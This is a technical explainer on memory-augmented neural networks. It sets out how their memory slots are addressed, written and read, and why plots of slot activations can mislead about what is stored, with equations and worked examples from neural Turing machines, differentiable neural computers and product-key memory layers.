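# Memory-augmented neural networks and what their memory slots reveal about stored content

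## What an external memory is and what its slot activations are

A memory-augmented neural network has a separate store of vectors that it can read from and write to while it processes its input. The store is usually a table. Each row is a slot (sometimes called a "location" or "cell") that holds one vector, and the number that identifies a slot is its index. Two groups published founding designs in October 2014. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), from Facebook, used such a table to answer questions about text. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), from Google DeepMind, used one to learn small algorithms such as copying and sorting.

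Most networks of this kind produce one number per slot whenever they use the table. Researchers can record these numbers, plot them and look for patterns, so the table is an attractive place to look for what a network has stored. Whether the numbers are useful for this depends on what they measure.

### One hidden vector and its limits

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it computes a new hidden vector from the item and the previous hidden vector, and that one vector has to carry everything from the past that later steps will need. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, adds learned gates that control when the hidden state takes in new information. It retains information for longer than a plain recurrent network, but it still has to store everything in one state of fixed size.

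Weston and colleagues objected that this kind of memory is usually "too small" and not divided into compartments, so that facts end up compressed together. Graves, Wayne and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) made a related complaint in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. In an ordinary network, the same weights and activity both compute and store information. The network therefore cannot allocate new storage when a task needs more, and it has trouble learning a procedure that works regardless of the values involved. A computer program that multiplies two numbers works the same way for any pair. It fetches the values at two addresses, and to multiply a different pair it only has to change the addresses.

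The objection is practical. Theorists had shown in 1995 that a recurrent network can in principle simulate any procedure if someone wires it properly. In their 2014 DeepMind paper, Graves and colleagues accept this but dispute that training finds the wiring easily. Their copy experiment gives the clearest evidence. They trained networks to take in a sequence of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors and then reproduce it. The LSTM copied sequences of those lengths almost perfectly but degraded rapidly beyond 20. The neural Turing machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 it made a few local errors and one larger one, in which it duplicated a vector and pushed all the later ones back a step. The table's 128 slots limited how long a sequence it could copy, because on longer sequences the writing wrapped around and overwrote earlier entries.

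The 2016 group found a wider gap on the harder task of following a path through a randomly generated graph. Their best LSTM averaged 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson after almost two million training examples. Their network, the differentiable neural computer, reached 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million. These results explain why researchers added a table, but the comparison is only with the standard sequence model of the time, not with later designs.

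### Controller, heads and table

The table has N slots, each holding a vector of M numbers, so M is the table's width. In the 2014 experiments, N was 128 and M was 20. A neural network called the controller does all the computing. It receives the input, produces the output and emits the signals that operate the table. In *Differentiable neural computers*, a plain-language account of the DeepMind work, Wayne and Graves (2016) compare the controller to a computer's processor and the table to its random-access memory.

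Heads, named after the read-write head of a Turing machine, connect the controller to the memory. A head is the group of controller outputs, with the operations they drive, that governs one read or one write, not a separate device that moves along the table. A read head produces a read weighting, with one number per slot, and returns the average of all the slot contents weighted by those numbers. A write head produces a write weighting, also with one number per slot, a vector to add, and a vector that controls how much of the old contents to erase. The weightings come from comparing a key vector with the slot contents, from moving to a neighbouring position, or from both.

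A conventional computer accesses one memory address at a time. The neural Turing machine reads from and writes to every slot to some degree, usually one slot heavily and the others hardly at all, because training by gradient descent needs operations that vary smoothly. If a read picked exactly one slot, no small adjustment could make the choice slightly better. The per-slot numbers researchers plot therefore exist because training requires them. As a result, a read also picks up a little content from other slots, and a write slightly changes them.

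Some information may never reach the table. A recurrent controller has its own hidden vector, which Graves and colleagues compare to the registers of a processor, and it can carry facts there from step to step. An item's absence from the table therefore does not prove that a network with a recurrent controller has lost it. Graves and colleagues point out that a feedforward controller, which has no such vector, often makes the network more transparent, because the pattern of reads and writes is easier to interpret than a hidden state.

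### Three quantities under one name

"Slot activation" can mean the write weighting, the read weighting or the slot contents. An invented example with four slots of width three shows how much these can differ. The network takes in "Mary is in the kitchen", then "John is in the garden", then the question "Where is Mary?" Every slot starts at zero, and the network erases nothing. The write head adds the vector (0.4, −0.9, 1.1) for the first sentence and (−1.3, 0.3, 0.6) for the second, each scaled by the write weighting.

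| Slot | Write weighting, sentence about Mary | Write weighting, sentence about John | Read weighting, question about Mary | Contents when the question arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.97 | (0.37, −0.86, 1.06) |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | (−1.25, 0.27, 0.60) |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (−0.01, −0.01, 0.02) |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (−0.01, −0.01, 0.02) |

Slot 2 is highly active by its write weighting but idle by its read weighting. (Strictly, a smooth read gives every slot some weight, so "never read" means a read weighting close to zero.) Its contents are three numbers that don't recognizably represent John or a garden. If someone plotted only the read weightings, they would take the slot for spare capacity. Plotting only the write weightings would show that the second sentence affected the slot, but not whether the vector encodes John, the garden, both, or just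 the fact that a second sentence arrived. If the question had been about John, the read column would presumably have changed while the rest of the table stayed the same.

In the neural Turing machine, how a write changes a slot depends on the write weighting multiplied by the erase and add vectors. If both vectors are close to zero, the slot barely changes, even with a weighting of 1. The weighting therefore shows where a write would land, but working out what changed also requires the vectors.

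The same separation appears in real experiments. In the 2016 work, Graves and colleagues gave their network a block puzzle. The network first received several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 4 left of 1", and then a cue naming one goal to carry out. It wrote the goals to its slots before the cue arrived, so it had to store goals that would never be cued, and a strong write for one of those need not lead to any read. In another experiment, the network received part of the London Underground map as triples of two stations and a line. The write weightings showed that each triple went to its own slot, but the researchers needed a logistic regression decoder, a simple statistical model that maps slot contents to names of stations and lines, to recover which triple a slot held.

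### How the contents get there

The meaning of an active slot also depends on who or what filled it. In the simplest designs, the programmer decides what each slot holds. The basic model of Weston and colleagues puts each incoming sentence, as text, into the next empty slot and never changes it. To answer a question, the model scores every slot against the question and takes the best match, then scores the slots again against both the question and that first match. Asked where the milk is, it first finds "Joe left the milk", then "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office". An active slot can therefore be read directly as a sentence, and its index gives that sentence's place in the story.

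Because anyone can read the memory's contents, researchers can distinguish storing a statement from using it. On the hardest version of the simulated stories, the model answered 18.5% of questions correctly when it retrieved one sentence and ignored the order in which sentences were written, 44.4% when it retrieved one and could compare their order, and 99.9% when it retrieved two and could compare their order. The stored sentences were the same in all three cases. The LSTM scored 29.0%. Weston and colleagues therefore attribute the model's mistakes to retrieving the wrong statement, since the right one was always in memory. A slot can also go unread because the search skips it. Scoring all 14 million statements in a larger memory was slow, so the group tried comparing a question only with statements that shared a word with it. This was about a thousand times faster, but it excluded answers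 that had no word in common with the question.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) kept one slot per sentence, up to the 50 most recent, and replaced the single best match with a smooth read weighting over all the slots. This let the model learn from questions and answers alone, whereas the earlier model needed training data in which someone had marked the sentences that support each answer. The new model was somewhat less accurate on bAbI, a set of twenty kinds of synthetic question about short stories. With 1,000 training problems per kind, its mean error was 12.6%, compared with 6.7% for the version trained with marked sentences. With 10,000 problems per kind, the errors were 4.2% and 3.2%.

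The read weighting can now be plotted, and the plot is easy to label because each slot belongs to a known sentence. But training doesn't directly reward the weighting for falling on the sentence a person would choose, only for helping to produce the right answer. The network also reads more than once per question, and those reads can differ, so anyone reporting that a slot was read should specify which read. On questions that need two supporting sentences, the error was 62.0% with one read and 15.6% with two. Each sentence also has two vectors, one that the network matches against the question and another that it returns, so "the contents" of a slot is ambiguous here.

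In the neural Turing machine and the differentiable neural computer, the controller learns rules during training for choosing which slot to use and what vector to put there, then applies them to each new sequence. In the 2014 experiments, the memory returned to its starting values before every sequence, so what slot 17 held in one run did not directly affect what it held in the next. Any regularity across runs has to come from the learned rules. The differentiable neural computer can also release a slot and reuse it, as Wayne and Graves describe, so one slot may hold unrelated things at different moments of the same run.

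In a third group of designs, the slot contents are learned during training, like any other weights, and stay fixed afterwards. During a run, the input changes only each slot's read weighting.

### Memories without slots

A network can have an external memory without slots. Le (2019), in *Memory and attention in deep learning*, classifies Memory Networks, the neural Turing machine and the differentiable neural computer as slot-based. Older associative memories instead spread what they stored across all the weights of a network. Munkhdalai, Sordoni and colleagues (2019), in *Metalearned Neural Memory*, built a trainable modern version. Their memory is a small three-layer feedforward network. The controller reads by passing a key vector through this network and taking the output as the retrieved value. It writes by supplying a key and a target value, and an update rule changes the memory network's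 weights so that the key produces an output closer to the target.

They object to tables partly because a table grows without bound if every item gets a new slot, and reading slows as it grows. They also argue that a table can only return blends of the vectors it holds, while a network can generalise to new keys. The results gave their case some support. On bAbI, their best version had a mean error of 0.55%, against 12.8% for the differentiable neural computer. But on a sorting task, an LSTM with an unbounded look-up table did best, which surprised them.

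The drawback is that this memory can't be plotted slot by slot, because a write can alter weights throughout the memory network and no row belongs to one item. Munkhdalai and colleagues instead measured how similar the value retrieved at a late step was to the values written at earlier steps. When the network read the question word "where", the retrieved value resembled what it had written at the location words of the story. An observer can use this method to infer when the retrieved material was probably written, without knowing where it is stored. The method would also work on a memory stored as a table, which suggests that slots make inspection easier but aren't required for it.

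Suppose that slot 12 of some network is active whenever the input mentions a city. The activation alone does not show what the slot holds, because it would look the same in several different cases. In the model of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, it may have nothing to do with cities, since slots there follow the order of the sentences, counted back from the question, and stories that mention a city at the same point would produce the same pattern. In a neural Turing machine, the slot might hold the city, the whole sentence around it, or a marker that helps the controller find the next slot. In a table fixed after training, the slot cannot hold the city from the input, because its contents are older than the input. To tell these cases apart, one has to find out which inputs were written to the slot, what a decoder can recover from its contents, and whether altering those contents changes the output.

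## How slots are addressed, written and read

Every design with a memory table needs a rule for choosing slots. Some rules step through the table in order, some select a slot that has been idle, and some compare a key with the slots and select the best matches. The rule determines whether an input is stored in a single slot, whether later inputs overwrite it, and whether neighbouring slots are related.

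### The neural Turing machine

The neural Turing machine of 2014 uses the same kind of weighting for reads and writes. Let $\mathbf{m}_t(i)$ be the contents of slot $i$ at step $t$, and let $w_t(i)$ be the weight a head gives to that slot. The weights of one head lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. A read returns the weighted sum of the contents:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,\mathbf{m}_t(i)$$

A write has two stages, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the gates of the LSTM. The head erases part of what each slot holds, then adds something new:

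$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}}_t(i) = \mathbf{m}_{t-1}(i)\odot\left[\mathbf{1}-w_t(i)\,\mathbf{e}_t\right]$$

$$\mathbf{m}_t(i) = \tilde{\mathbf{m}}_t(i) + w_t(i)\,\mathbf{a}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the erase vector, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the add vector, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Erasing clears an entry completely only if its erase value and the slot's weight both equal 1. Otherwise, part of the old value remains and the new one is added to it. Each entry has its own erase value, so a write can replace half of a vector and keep the other half. When several heads write at once, all erasing comes before any adding, and the order of the heads makes no difference. The final contents therefore don't show which head contributed what.

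Both operations need a weighting, and the head computes it in four steps, starting with content. The controller emits a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ as wide as a slot, and the head compares it with every slot by cosine similarity $K$. This measure is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive number $\beta_t$, the key strength, controls how much a better match counts:

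$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t,\mathbf{m}_t(i)]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t,\mathbf{m}_t(j)]\right)}$$

If two slots have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the key, the better match gets about 1.2 times the other's weight at a strength of 1 and about 55 times at a strength of 20.

The interpolation gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, then mixes this content weighting with the weighting the same head used at the previous step:

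$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1-g_t)\,w_{t-1}$$

A gate of 1 keeps only the content match, and a gate of 0 ignores the key and stays where the head was. Next comes the shift. The head emits a weight $s_t$ for each allowed move, for example one slot back, no move and one slot forward, and the weighting moves accordingly:

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i-j)$$

The indices wrap around, so the slot after the last one is slot 0. In one variant, the controller emits a single number instead of a set of weights, and 6.7 means a move of 6 with weight 0.3 and of 7 with weight 0.7. Unless the shift puts all its weight on one move, it blurs the weighting, so the last step sharpens the result with an exponent $\gamma_t$ of at least 1:

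$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}$$

In an example table of four slots, numbered 0 to 3, the content step gives the weights (0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05). The gate is 1, so these weights pass through unchanged. The shift puts weight 0.9 on a move of +1 and 0.1 on no move, so each slot receives 0.9 of its left neighbour's weight and 0.1 of its own. Slot 2 gets 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. Slot 0 gets 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055, where the first term comes from slot 3 because the shift wraps around.

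| Step | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content weighting | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the gate ($g$ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the shift | 0.055 | 0.170 | 0.725 | 0.050 |
| After sharpening ($\gamma$ = 2) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.939 | 0.004 |

Sharpening squares each number and divides by the sum of the squares, about 0.560. The head acts on slot 2 even though the key matched slot 1. Someone who saw only the final weighting could easily conclude that slot 2 resembled the key, when it barely matched.

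Suppose the head now writes with this weighting to a table whose slots each hold two numbers. The erase vector is (1, 0) after rounding, and the add vector is (0.5, 0.5). If slot 2 held (2.0, −1.0), it now holds (0.59, −0.53), whereas a perfectly sharp write would have left (0.5, −0.5). Slot 1 gets a weight of only 0.052, but its contents also change, for example from (3.0, 1.0) to (2.87, 1.03).

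Such errors are small in one step but can grow over many. If the head repeated the shift in this example ten times without sharpening, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of a perfectly focused weight would have made all ten moves. Graves and colleagues thought their copying network would probably have lost precision this way without the sharpening step.

The gate and the shift allow three kinds of access. A head can go to the slot that matches its key, to a slot a fixed distance from the match, or onward from its previous position. Graves and colleagues found that built-in shifts were essential for some kinds of generalisation, even though content addressing could in principle provide all three kinds of access by itself if each slot stored its own position.

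What can be learned from inspecting the slots depends largely on which kind of access the network has learned. A network that moves one slot forward with every input, as the copying network did, stores consecutive inputs in neighbouring slots, but the equations don't require this. In their 2016 paper, Graves and colleagues listed weaknesses of their own neural Turing machine. It cannot stop one block of stored data from running into another, and it cannot mark a slot as free again. Once the write head jumps elsewhere by content, the read head cannot recover the order of the writes before and after the jump. Neighbouring slots therefore indicate consecutive writes only within an unbroken run of shifts.

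### What the differentiable neural computer changed

The 2016 design dropped shifts between neighbouring slots. It kept content addressing and added one record of how heavily each slot is in use and another of the order in which the network wrote to the slots. It has one write head and several read heads.

The usage $u_t(i)$ of a slot is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0. Writing to the slot raises it. Only a free gate can lower it, and there is one such gate $f^r_t$ for each read head $r$. It says whether the network can release the slots that head has just read. With $w^{w}$ for the write weighting and $w^{r}$ for the weighting of read head $r$, the update is

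$$\psi_t(i) = \prod_r \left(1 - f^r_t\,w^{r}_{t-1}(i)\right)$$

$$u_t(i) = \left(u_{t-1}(i) + w^{w}_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\,w^{w}_{t-1}(i)\right)\psi_t(i)$$

The factor $\psi_t(i)$ is the fraction of usage that slot $i$ retains. If a slot has usage 0.2 and receives a write of weight 0.9, its usage rises to 0.92. If one head then reads it with weight 0.95 and a free gate of 1, its usage falls to 5% of that value, or 0.046, and the slot is available again.

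To find a slot for new material, the network sorts the slots from least to most used. If $\phi(1)$ is the index of the least used slot, $\phi(2)$ the next, and so on, the allocation weighting is

$$a_t(\phi(j)) = \left(1-u_t(\phi(j))\right)\prod_{i=1}^{j-1} u_t(\phi(i))$$

Each slot can get only the weight left over from emptier slots. With usages of (0.9, 0.1, 1.0, 0.4), slot 1 gets 0.9, slot 3 gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, slot 0 gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004, and slot 2 gets nothing. If every slot is fully used, all the weights are zero and the network has to free some space before it can allocate again.

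The write weighting then combines allocation with a content lookup $c^{w}_t$, which lets the network revise a slot it has already filled:

$$w^{w}_t = g^{w}_t\left[g^{a}_t\,a_t + (1-g^{a}_t)\,c^{w}_t\right]$$

In a differentiable neural computer, the allocation gate $g^{a}$ chooses between a new slot and an old one, and the write gate $g^{w}$ can switch off writing, so a write weighting can sum to less than 1. In a neural Turing machine it always sums to 1, even at steps that change almost nothing. A plot of write weightings is therefore a more reliable guide to when memory changes in a differentiable neural computer than in a neural Turing machine.

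The record of order is the temporal link matrix, a table with one row and one column per slot. Its entry $L_t(i,j)$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot $i$ directly after slot $j$. To maintain it, the network keeps a precedence weighting $p_t$, which says how far each slot was the last one written:

$$p_t = \Big(1-\sum_i w^{w}_t(i)\Big)p_{t-1} + w^{w}_t$$

$$L_t(i,j) = \left(1-w^{w}_t(i)-w^{w}_t(j)\right)L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^{w}_t(i)\,p_{t-1}(j)$$

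The diagonal stays at zero, because a link from a slot to itself wouldn't lead to another slot. Suppose the network writes sharply to slot 3, then slot 0, then slot 2. The matrix then has a 1 for "0 after 3" and for "2 after 0". Multiplying the matrix by a read weighting focused on slot 3 gives a weighting focused on slot 0, and multiplying again gives slot 2. If the network later rewrites slot 0, a new link from slot 2 replaces the old links to and from it. If steps without a write come between two writes, the matrix still links them, because $p_t$ keeps its old value during those steps.

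Each read head has a read mode, three weights that sum to 1 and mix a step backward through the links, a content lookup $c^{r}_t$ and a step forward:

$$w^{r}_t = \pi_t(1)\,L_t^{\top}w^{r}_{t-1} + \pi_t(2)\,c^{r}_t + \pi_t(3)\,L_t\,w^{r}_{t-1}$$

The network writes before it reads, so a read can return something stored at the same step.

These rules favour one slot per input, because new material goes to free slots and a filled slot stays marked as in use until the network reads and releases it. Graves and colleagues trained a network with 256 slots to follow paths through graphs, then changed the number of slots without retraining. The number of slots it needed rose with the number of connections in the graph, which is consistent with each connection taking one slot. Slots are also reused. A network with ten slots, given ten short sequences to copy in turn (50 vectors in all), released each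 slot right after reading it and refilled the same slots repeatedly. Because a slot's contents can change in this way, a description of them must specify the time as well as the slot's index.

Neighbouring indices have no significance in this design. At the start every usage is 0, so the formula gives the whole weight to whichever slot the sorting routine lists first. If the routine breaks ties by index, an empty table fills from one end to the other, and a plot may show a diagonal that reflects only the sorting. The link matrix records the order in which slots were written.

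### Stale contents and blurred links

Freeing a slot changes its usage but leaves its contents in place. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, examined the network's internal activity on a longer version of the repeated copying task and found that the leftover contents cause errors. To find the start of each sequence, the network can tag the slot that holds the first item and look for the tag later. From the second sequence onward, the lookup can match both the current tagged slot and the old one, which the network has freed but not emptied. The original design failed when the number of sequences grew. Csordás and Schmidhuber multiplied the contents of each slot by its retention factor $\psi$, so that freeing a slot also erases it, and the modified network solved the task.

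They suspected that the original network coped with short versions by using a different key for each sequence, but they could not confirm this because the keys and the vectors the network writes are hard to interpret. The result means that a slot in a decoded table may hold material the network has finished with. The slot's usage value at the step being decoded helps to distinguish this material from what is still in use.

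Content lookup uses cosine similarity to compare the key with the whole slot, including the data to be retrieved, which the key can't contain. Suppose a slot is ten numbers wide and holds a tag of 1 in one position and data of size 1 in each of the other nine. A key that contains only the tag has a similarity of 1/√10, about 0.32, to that slot. When even the right slot scores this low, the weighting over the whole table becomes flat. Csordás and Schmidhuber had the controller emit a mask that hides the irrelevant positions in both the key and the slots, which raises the similarity in this example to 1. A flat read weighting in the original design may therefore come from how it computes similarity, so it doesn't show that the network learned to blend many slots.

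The temporal links also degrade. Any write that spreads over several slots weakens all their links and adds noise, and the error compounds with each step along the chain. Ten steps through links of strength 0.8 would leave about a tenth of the weight on the right slot. In the repeated copying task, a network with the improved release mechanism but unrepaired links gave the forward links slightly more weight at the start of a block and otherwise relied on content lookup. Csordás and Schmidhuber think it probably used a learned counter as the key. If so, the slots hold a position marker along with the data, and a decoder may pick up either. Their repair raises each link weighting to a power and rescales it, much like sharpening in the neural Turing machine. They report a mean error on the bAbI questions 43% lower than the original design's, but sharpening the links made results worse on a task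 that required recalling the next item in a list.

### Writing to the least recently used slot

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler write rule, without links or shifts. Its network is designed to learn a new class of images from one or two examples. Order matters little for this task, so the network writes only to the slots it has just read or the slots it has used least.

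Their usage measure counts reads as well as writes, and old use fades by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$u_t = \lambda\,u_{t-1} + w^{r}_t + w^{w}_t$$

From this the network builds a least-used weighting $\ell_t$, which is 1 for the slots with the lowest usage and 0 for the rest. The number of slots that get a 1 equals the number of reads per step, so with one read only a single slot qualifies. A learned gate $g$ then chooses between updating and replacing, and the network adds its key to the chosen slots:

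$$w^{w}_t = g\,w^{r}_{t-1} + (1-g)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

$$\mathbf{m}_t(i) = \mathbf{m}_{t-1}(i) + w^{w}_t(i)\,\mathbf{k}_t$$

Before each write, the network sets the least used slot to zero. Santoro and colleagues note that it does this even when it writes the new material to the slot it has just read, in which case the least used memory is lost. A plot of write weightings would not show this loss, because the erased slot's write weight at that step can be close to zero.

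The test used handwritten characters from many alphabets. In each episode, the network received 50 images from five classes it had not been trained on, with freshly shuffled labels, and had to predict the label of each image. It was right 82.8% of the time on the second image of a class and 98.1% on the tenth, compared with 49.5% and 62.5% for an LSTM. In a version with longer labels, the same network with the access rules of the neural Turing machine could not match these results, which suggests that the write rule matters and not just the presence of a table.

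The correct label for an image arrived one step late, together with the next image. A useful memory therefore had to combine an image from one step with its label from the next, so it would not correspond to a single input. A class may also be spread over several slots. *Augmented Memory Networks for Streaming-Based Active One-Shot Learning* (2019), which applied the same rule to a stream of examples, points out that a new class will most likely go to the least used slot. A later example of that class can update the most recently used slot if the previous example belonged to the same class. Otherwise, it may go to another little-used slot.

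The two usage rules also treat unread slots in opposite ways. In the differentiable neural computer, an unread slot keeps its usage and stays protected from allocation, while under the least-recently-used rule it becomes the next candidate for deletion. A long gap in a read plot therefore points to a stored fact in the first design, but quite possibly to a slot about to lose its contents in the second. Indices carry no order here either, because the network chooses slots by history and similarity, not position.

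Plots of reads also need careful interpretation, because their sharpness depends on the read formula. The published formula has no key strength. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the best match can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of the worst, and no slot in a table of 128 can receive more than about 5.5% of a read. An implementation that adds a strength parameter can produce much sharper plots from similar contents.

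### Slots with learned addresses

In the designs so far, slots differ only in their index and history. In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) gave each slot a content vector and an address vector. The content vector starts at zero in every episode, and the controller rewrites it during the episode. Training adjusts the address vector, which then stays fixed. The network compares its key with both vectors together, so it can look for a particular item, a particular place, or a combination of the two.

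They added a version of the least-recently-used idea that works on the match scores directly. If $z_t$ holds the scores of all the slots, each already multiplied by a key strength, the network keeps a running average $v_t$ and subtracts part of it before turning the scores into weights:

$$v_t = 0.1\,v_{t-1} + 0.9\,z_t$$

$$w_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_t - \rho_t\,v_{t-1}\right)$$

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The controller sets $\rho_t$ between 0 and 1, and at 0 the weights depend only on how well each slot matches the key. When $\rho_t$ is high, a slot that matches the key well can still get a low weight because it also matched well recently.

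Learned addresses give each slot's index some stable meaning, which indices in the other rewritable tables lack. All the contents are zero at the start of an episode, so only the addresses distinguish the slots, and the network can learn to send certain kinds of input to the same slots every time. Neighbouring slots are still no more alike than distant ones unless training happens to make their addresses similar.

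Fixed addresses can make read weightings misleading, however, because a read returns the slot's address vector along with its contents. In early experiments, Gulcehre and colleagues found networks that used the addresses as extra trained weights and ignored the contents. The read weightings of such a network are active even though it is not using the slots as memory. To counter this, the group added a training penalty that pushed reads toward slots that had also received writes. They also set aside one slot for steps when the network does not need memory. The network discards anything it reads from or writes to this slot, but the slot could easily be the most active row in a plot of the weightings.

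Their network also came in a discrete version that accesses exactly one slot at a time, without leakage into others. A slot can still receive several writes over time. During training, the network picks a slot at random according to the weights, and afterwards it always takes the slot with the largest weight. Gradients can't pass through a random pick, so the group trained it by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers. On bAbI, the discrete version with a recurrent controller did better than the smooth one.

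### Reading and writing only a few slots

Smooth access to every slot takes a lot of computation. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, found that a neural Turing machine with a million slots took 12 seconds for the forward and backward passes of one training step, while their sparse access memory took 7 milliseconds.

It keeps only the $K$ best matches for each read, typically four or eight, and sets all the other read weights to exactly zero. Writes go either to the slots it has just read or to the one it has left alone longest:

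$$w^{w}_t = \alpha_t\left(\gamma_t\,w^{r}_{t-1} + (1-\gamma_t)\,I_t\right)$$

Here $I_t$ is 1 for the least recently accessed slot and 0 elsewhere, $\alpha_t$ sets how much to write, and $\gamma_t$, now a gate rather than the sharpening exponent, controls the balance between the two destinations. A write changes at most $K$ + 1 slots. The network measures idleness by counting the steps since a slot's combined read and write weight last exceeded a small threshold, usually 0.005. It finds the best matches quickly with an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which it rebuilds periodically.

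The sparse network learned copying about as well as the dense ones did, and it learned paired-item recall and sorting faster. A sparse version of the differentiable neural computer solved 19 of the 20 types of bAbI question.

Sparse weightings are easier to inspect because a slot outside the top $K$ contributes nothing to that step's read. An unread slot may still have been a good match, since it may have ranked fifth when $K$ was four, or the approximate search may have missed it.

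Whether a slot holds a single input depends on where the gate directs the write. The network clears the least recently accessed slot before writing to it, so that slot then holds only the new input. Writes to slots the network has just read add to the existing contents, which can become a sum of several inputs. As before, a slot's position doesn't affect whether it is chosen. Overwriting becomes rarer as the table grows. Rae and colleagues left the mechanism for freeing slots out of their sparse differentiable neural computer because reuse matters less when there are many more slots.

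### Product keys

Rae and colleagues reduced the computation needed for search by accepting approximate answers, but their method also needs an index that is updated as the table changes. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to search a very large table exactly. Its memory is a layer inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and the memory's contents are fixed once training ends. Each slot has a key, used only to find the slot, and a value, the vector that a read returns.

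The trick is to build the keys from halves. The layer stores two lists of half-keys, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and $c'_1, \dots, c'_n$, and every pair $(c_i, c'_j)$ serves as the key of one slot. Two lists of $n$ half-keys therefore address $N = n^2$ slots. The layer computes a query from its input, splits it into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$, and scores a slot by the sum of two inner products:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_1\cdot c_i + q_2\cdot c'_j$$

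To find the $k$ best slots, the lookup takes the $k$ best half-keys from each list, forms all $k^2$ pairs and keeps the top $k$. This can't miss a better slot, because if $c_i$ is not among the best $k$ in its list, $k$ other half-keys score at least as high. Pairing each of them with the same $c'_j$ gives $k$ slots that score at least as high as $(i,j)$, so $(i,j)$ isn't needed in the top $k$. The same argument works for the other list.

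In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues used two lists of 512 half-keys to address 512 × 512 = 262,144 slots. An ordinary search would compare the query with all 262,144 full keys. Searching the two lists takes 1,024 half-length comparisons, which require the same arithmetic as 512 full ones. Keeping the best $k$ = 32 half-keys from each list then gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 candidate pairs. The group's formula for the amount of computation, proportional to $\sqrt{N}+k^2$, treats each pair as a full comparison. The total is then 1,536 full comparisons, about 171 times fewer than in the ordinary search. The actual reduction can be larger, because the layer scores each pair by adding two numbers it has already computed.

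The layer then applies a softmax to the $k$ highest scores and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding values. The weights always sum to 1, even if none of the selected slots matches the query well, so a large weight means only that a slot scored higher than the others selected. The layer runs four searches in parallel, each with its own query and half-keys but with shared values. The group saw very little overlap between the slots that different searches selected for the same input. One input, here a word or part of a word, can draw on up to 128 slots, so it is not sensible to look for a single slot that corresponds to it.

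Inputs do not overwrite slots while the trained model runs. During training, each input updates only the values of the slots it selects, but adjusting a half-key changes how the layer finds all 512 slots that share it.

*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) kept the method because approximate search indexes are hard to use while the keys are still changing in training. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), which also uses it, describes the slots as a square grid and stores the value for the pair $(i,j)$ at index $n \times i + j$. Slots in the same row share their first half-key, and slots in the same column share their second. With $n$ = 512, slots 1000 and 1001 are both in row 1, so an input that scores high on their shared half-key raises the scores of both. Slot 1512 is directly below slot 1000 and shares its second half-key. Slots 511 and 512 have consecutive indices but share neither half-key,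 because one ends row 0 and the other begins row 1. Distance within a row has no meaning, because the half-keys start out random and nothing in the method sorts them. Slot 1000 is therefore no more closely related to slot 1001 than to slot 600, which is in the same row.

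## Plotting which slots are used at each step

Training determines which slots a network uses, within the limits set by the addressing rules. To see which slots these are, researchers run the trained network on an input sequence, save each head's weighting at every step and plot the weightings as a heatmap. Slots run along one axis and time along the other, and the brightness of a cell shows the weight of one slot at one step. A neural Turing machine with 128 slots takes 41 steps to copy 20 vectors, counting one step for the end marker, so each head's plot has 5,248 cells.

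In 2014, Graves and colleagues plotted the weightings as heatmaps on the same time axis as the other signals, because the weightings alone don't show what a head wrote. One column has the inputs, add vectors and write weightings, and the other has the outputs, read vectors and read weightings. In the heatmaps, black means a weight of 0 and white means a weight of 1.

Each weighting also has to be matched to the right step, and the right step depends on the network's design. Faria and Candido Junior (2026) simplified the original network in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* so that a computer can process many steps at once. Their heads read and write with the weighting from the previous step, then move. Plotting the newest weighting beside the current input would therefore show every item one slot too far along when the write head is moving forward.

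### Diagonals, blurs and dark bands

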